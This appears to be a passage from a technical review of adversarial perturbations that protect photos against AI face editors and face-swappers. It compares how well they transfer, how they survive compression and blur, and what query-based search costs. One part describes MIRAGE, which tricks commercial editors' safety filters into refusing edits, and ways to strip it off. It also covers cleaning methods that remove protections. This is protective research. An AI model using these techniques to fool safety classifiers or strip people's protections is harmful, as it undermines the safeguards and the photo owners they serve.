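Most of the protections did much better on the face editor than on the face-swapping models. DF-RAP disrupted nearly every SimSwap output but almost no InfoSwap output, so a protection's success on one face-swapping model is weak evidence that it will work on another. Huang and colleagues' method had success rates between 40 and 83 percent on the four face-swapping models, but it learns its perturbations by running a face-swapping model during training.

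The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. DF-RAP's average distance on SimSwap was 0.0495, yet 98.9 percent of its outputs reportedly exceeded 0.05, probably because the two figures use different distance measures. The test also covers only one of the two people involved. A face swap puts a face from one photo into another, and Huang and colleagues perturbed only the photo that receives the face. Protecting the person whose face is taken would require perturbing the other photo.

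### Transfer to commercial services

Protections computed on an open diffusion model have barely transferred to commercial editors. Nasery and colleagues computed four white-box protections on a small version of FLUX.2 and tested them on 148 photos. Edits failed in only 2 to 14 percent of cases. The best of the four was TDAE, a method designed to transfer between models, from *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025). Even these rates may overstate the protections' effect, because editors sometimes fail on unprotected photos. In tests by Grebe and colleagues, about a fifth of FLUX.2's edits failed without any perturbation.

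Nasery and colleagues had far more success attacking the safety filters that check pictures before an editor changes them. Their perturbation, MIRAGE, makes a filter classify an ordinary photo as prohibited content, so the service refuses the edit whatever the instruction. They computed it on open models, without gradients from the services. GPT-Image refused edits to all the perturbed photos, Grok to 94.0 percent and Gemini to 88.5 percent. These rates are for an L∞ budget of 16 brightness levels, which can leave visible traces. At 4 levels, in a smaller test on photos of people, the rates fell to between 17 and 50 percent.

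Attacks on such filters may transfer better than attacks on editing models, because the filters all do a similar task, while the editors behind them can differ greatly. But the protection lasts only as long as the filter keeps wrongly blocking the photo, and it does nothing against an open editor without a filter. A social network's own filter could also wrongly block the photo when the owner tries to post it.

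A photo's owner can still use queries to check whether a transferred perturbation works. If they send the protected photo to a service ten times with the same instruction and every edit fails, they can be 95 percent confident that such edits fail at least 74 percent of the time. Ten calls take at most five minutes, at 15 to 30 seconds each.

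## Does the perturbation still work after the image is shared?

The perturbation often stops working once the image is shared, unless the attacker prepared for how the photo would be processed afterward. JPEG compression alone can remove almost all of a strong perturbation's effect, and using a different editor can remove most of it. Nearly all the evidence comes from perturbations computed with gradients, so it shows how a query-based attack can fail but not how often.

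### Between the test and the use

A query-based attack tunes η to one model, one edit and one exact array of pixel values. Saving the photo rounds these values, and a social network may then shrink and compress the file. Whoever edits the photo may crop it, request a different edit, use a different model or try to remove the perturbation.

Faint perturbations are easily lost when an image is shared. On GANimation, IT-NES's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.82. Spread over 49,152 values, that is a typical change of one or two brightness levels, and JPEG compression often changes values by more.

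IT-SimBA makes larger but isolated changes, which JPEG also tends to erase. JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by the strengths of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds each strength to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose IT-SimBA changes one pixel of a greyscale block by a fifth of the brightness range, or 51 levels. This shifts each of the 64 strengths by about 51/√64, or 6. At quality 50, the standard rounding steps range from 10 to 121. Most fine patterns in a photo have strengths near zero, so JPEG rounds a shift of 6 back to zero. IT-SimBA accepted about 148 changes per GANimation photo. Each photo has 256 blocks, so few blocks would contain several changes that could add up. By this calculation, compression would remove much of the perturbation, but a test could show otherwise.

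Smoother perturbations should survive better. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which protects photos against models that learn a person's face, places its perturbation in low and middle frequencies, and the pattern remained visible after compression at quality 75 and 50. A querying attacker could run SimBA with low-frequency waves. This would not add queries per step, but the attack might need more steps if the editor responds mainly to fine detail.

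### Compression and blur

Baek and colleagues tested seven protections on eight deepfake generators. Three edit attributes (StarGAN, StyleCLIP and DiffAE) and five swap faces (SimSwap, pSp-mix, BlendFace, DiffSwap and DiffFace). Before passing a protected photo to the generator, they compressed it, blurred it or added noise. Five of the protections use gradients, and the other two, SCOL and NullSwap, use trained networks that need no access to the target generator. None of the seven finds its perturbation by querying the generator.

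The table gives the mean squared error between StarGAN's normal output and its output for the protected photo. The usual threshold for visible distortion is 0.05. The blur-prepared method is the 2020 white-box attack by Ruiz and colleagues. The JPEG-prepared method is DF-RAP, which approximates JPEG compression when computing the perturbation.

| Treatment of the photo | PGD, no preparation | Prepared for blur | Prepared for JPEG |
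|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3715 | 0.3003 | 0.2694 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.1190 | 0.0796 | 0.3342 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.0021 | 0.0596 | 0.1142 |
| blur | 0.0562 | 0.3166 | 0.0185 |
| black and white specks | 1.2037 | 0.2479 | 0.2259 |

PGD caused by far the most distortion on untouched photos, but compression at quality 70 removed 99.8 percent of it. Each method built to withstand one of the two treatments did so, but lost much more of its effect to the other treatment. The result also depends on the generator. At quality 70, the average error PGD caused was still 0.2187 on StyleCLIP and 0.1913 on pSp-mix, well above the threshold.

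The blur in the table may be milder than its label, σ = 3, suggests. Blurring at σ = 1 left PGD's error on StarGAN unchanged to four decimals, which is what would happen with a filter only one pixel wide.

Baek and colleagues also compute a robustness score, the loss after a treatment divided by the loss before it, averaged over all treatments and measures. This score can be misleading. PGD gets 0.70 on StarGAN because random noise hardly affects it, even though its effect collapses under JPEG. It gets 0.997 on DiffFace, but it had almost no effect there even before treatment, with an error of only 0.0069.

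*Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in white-box tests on StarGAN. Averaged over many strengths of blur and compression, a perturbation prepared for blur succeeded on every blurred photo but only 17 percent of compressed ones. DF-RAP succeeded on 52 percent of compressed photos and 17 percent of blurred ones. *Anti-Forgery* (2022), which changes colours and was presented as robust, had the lowest average robustness on StarGAN in both studies.

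Baek and colleagues' comparison supports a trade-off between robustness and effectiveness on untouched photos, but does not prove their conclusion that it is inevitable. Li and colleagues' method distorted StarGAN's output on CelebA photos more than six rival methods did, and was also one of the two most robust. However, its perturbations were somewhat larger, which may explain both results.

Preparing a perturbation for one known type of processing, such as JPEG compression, is simpler with queries than with gradients. *TAFIM* (2021) found that compression easily made its protected images ineffective, and had to replace JPEG with a differentiable approximation because the rounding in real JPEG has no useful gradient. An attacker using queries can compress each candidate with ordinary software before sending it, which takes no extra queries as long as the steps are large or smooth enough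 to survive the compression.

### Deliberate cleaning

Someone who suspects that a photo is protected can try to clean it. *Anti-Forgery* describes an earlier method, MagDR, that defeated protections by reconstructing the input image. MIRAGE protects a photo by making the safety filters of commercial editors refuse it. Nasery and colleagues tested several kinds of cleaning on 48 MIRAGE-protected photos of people. The table gives the percentage of photos that the editors still refused.

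| Treatment | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| blur, JPEG at quality 50, halving the size, or a simulated screenshot | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| evening out the brightness distribution | 93.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 |
| greyscale | 89.6 | 77.1 | 85.4 |
| square crop with more contrast and sharpening | 73.0 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| denoising with an open diffusion editor | 56.2 | 64.6 | 78.0 |
| reversing the perturbation with open embedding models | 8.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |

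MIRAGE probably resists ordinary processing because Nasery and colleagues included similar processing when preparing it. At each of 5,000 steps, they applied a random crop, resizing, blur, JPEG compression or flip before computing the gradient. Greyscale and brightness adjustment, which they did not include, weakened the perturbation more than blur or JPEG compression did.

The reversal attack worked best against the filters. It used 2,000 gradient steps on four open models to move the photo away from the prohibited concepts that MIRAGE had moved it towards, but this also damaged some photos. When Nasery and colleagues also counted an edit as failed if it no longer showed the same person, the measured protection rate rose from 8.3 to 47.9 percent for GPT-Image but stayed below 15 percent for Gemini and Grok.

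These rates do not apply to perturbations found by queries, because IT-SimBA and IT-NES target the editor's output instead of a filter and, in their basic form, do not account for any image processing. But any protection is at a disadvantage because the owner cannot change a photo that others have already saved, while the person editing it can keep trying new ways to remove the protection.

The editor's developer can also have it clean each image before editing. In white-box tests, Ruiz and colleagues trained StarGAN on perturbed images and blurred each input. These defenses reduced the success rate of an iterative attack from 100 percent to 37 percent, even though the attacker knew the exact blur.

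### A different edit or editor

Changing the edit seems to matter less for neutralising than for distortion, judging by the 2020 white-box tests on GANimation. To prepare the perturbation for all expressions, Ruiz and colleagues also compared summing the losses over every expression at each step with switching to a new expression at each step in those tests. Summing worked better for neutralising, leaving the output an average of 0.00002 from the original photo, compared with 0.00008 for switching. For distortion, switching was better, with 76 percent success compared with 54 percent for summing.

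Li and colleagues directly tested whether perturbations found by queries still work on a different editor. They estimated gradients with NES, fed them into a diffusion model that gradually rebuilt the photo with the perturbation in it, and then tried the protected photos on other face editors. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a distance above 0.05.

| Perturbation made on | Tested on StarGAN | Tested on FPGAN | Tested on AttentionGAN |
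|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 96.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| FPGAN | 86.4 | 94.0 | 50.4 |
| AttentionGAN | 70.4 | 51.6 | 68.0 |

If an owner protects a photo against StarGAN and someone edits it with either of the other editors, the perturbation's success rate falls by more than two thirds. The drop is much smaller when perturbations made on the other editors are used against StarGAN, and those made on AttentionGAN worked slightly better on StarGAN than on AttentionGAN itself. StarGAN seems easy to distort with almost any suitable perturbation, so success on it is weak evidence that a perturbation will work on other editors. Running the search on the editor that is harder to distort would therefore be safer.

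These query-based perturbations transferred worse than others when made on StarGAN, though query-based perturbations do not necessarily do so. Venom, which trains a surrogate, reached 91.6 percent on FPGAN and 70.0 percent on AttentionGAN with perturbations also made on StarGAN. All three editors are GANs, so the test does not show whether the perturbations would transfer to a diffusion editor. Li and colleagues measured resistance to compression, blur and downscaling only for the white-box version of their method.

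Baek and colleagues suggest that strong results on a single generator may reflect overfitting. PGD perturbations made for DiffAE produced an error of 0.1186 on DiffAE and about 0.0496 on StarGAN. CMUA perturbations, which they optimised for DiffAE and SimSwap together, produced an error of only 0.0211 on DiffAE but 0.0562 on StarGAN. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, but the gain on StarGAN is small. Their tables list identical scores for CMUA and another combined method, LEAT, on three of four unseen generators, which looks like a copying error.

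### What robustness costs in queries

The general remedy is to minimise or maximise the average loss over several treatments T₁, …, T_m of the photo:

(1/m) · [L(G(T₁(x + η)), r₁) + … + L(G(T_m(x + η)), r_m)].

For neutralising, each target rᵢ should be the original photo after the same treatment, Tᵢ(x). Otherwise the loss would penalise an output for staying cropped. For distortion, the reference is G(Tᵢ(x)), and computing these references takes m extra queries at the start.

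Each evaluation of this average takes m queries, so with ten treatments, the 231 evaluations that LTP needed on GANimation become 2,310 queries. At 15 to 30 seconds and an assumed 5 cents per query, each photo would take 10 to 19 hours and cost about $116. Covering five edits as well would take 11,550 queries, or two to four days, and cost about $578.

These figures assume that the search needs no more evaluations than before, which is probably too optimistic because one perturbation now has to work in many situations. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) used NES on an image classifier to find perturbations that kept working when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees. The perturbations succeeded on 95.7 percent of randomly transformed copies, but finding them took an average of 3.78 million queries per picture, compared with 24,780 for ordinary targeted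 attacks. The test covered only ten pictures, and such rotations change a picture far more than mild compression does.

An attacker can reduce computation by applying one treatment per step and varying it between steps, instead of applying every treatment at each step. In white-box tests with several kinds of blur, Ruiz and colleagues found that this protected images about as well as averaging over K blurs and was roughly K times faster. Their printed formula blurs the editor's output, but the method's purpose requires blurring the input.

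Among query-based attacks, this shortcut suits NES best, because each pair of measurements can use a different treatment without adding queries, although this makes its gradient estimate noisier. For SimBA and Square Attack, changing the treatment at every step roughly doubles the queries per proposal, because they have to query the current image again with the new treatment, as they would after a change of instruction. They could also accept a step that helps after one treatment but hurts after the others.

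Running the ordinary search first and then testing the result on all ten treatments may take the fewest queries, because the tests add only ten to LTP's 231. If the owner knows where they will post the photo, they can upload it privately, download the site's version and test that file too. They need the averaged loss only if the perturbation fails these tests.
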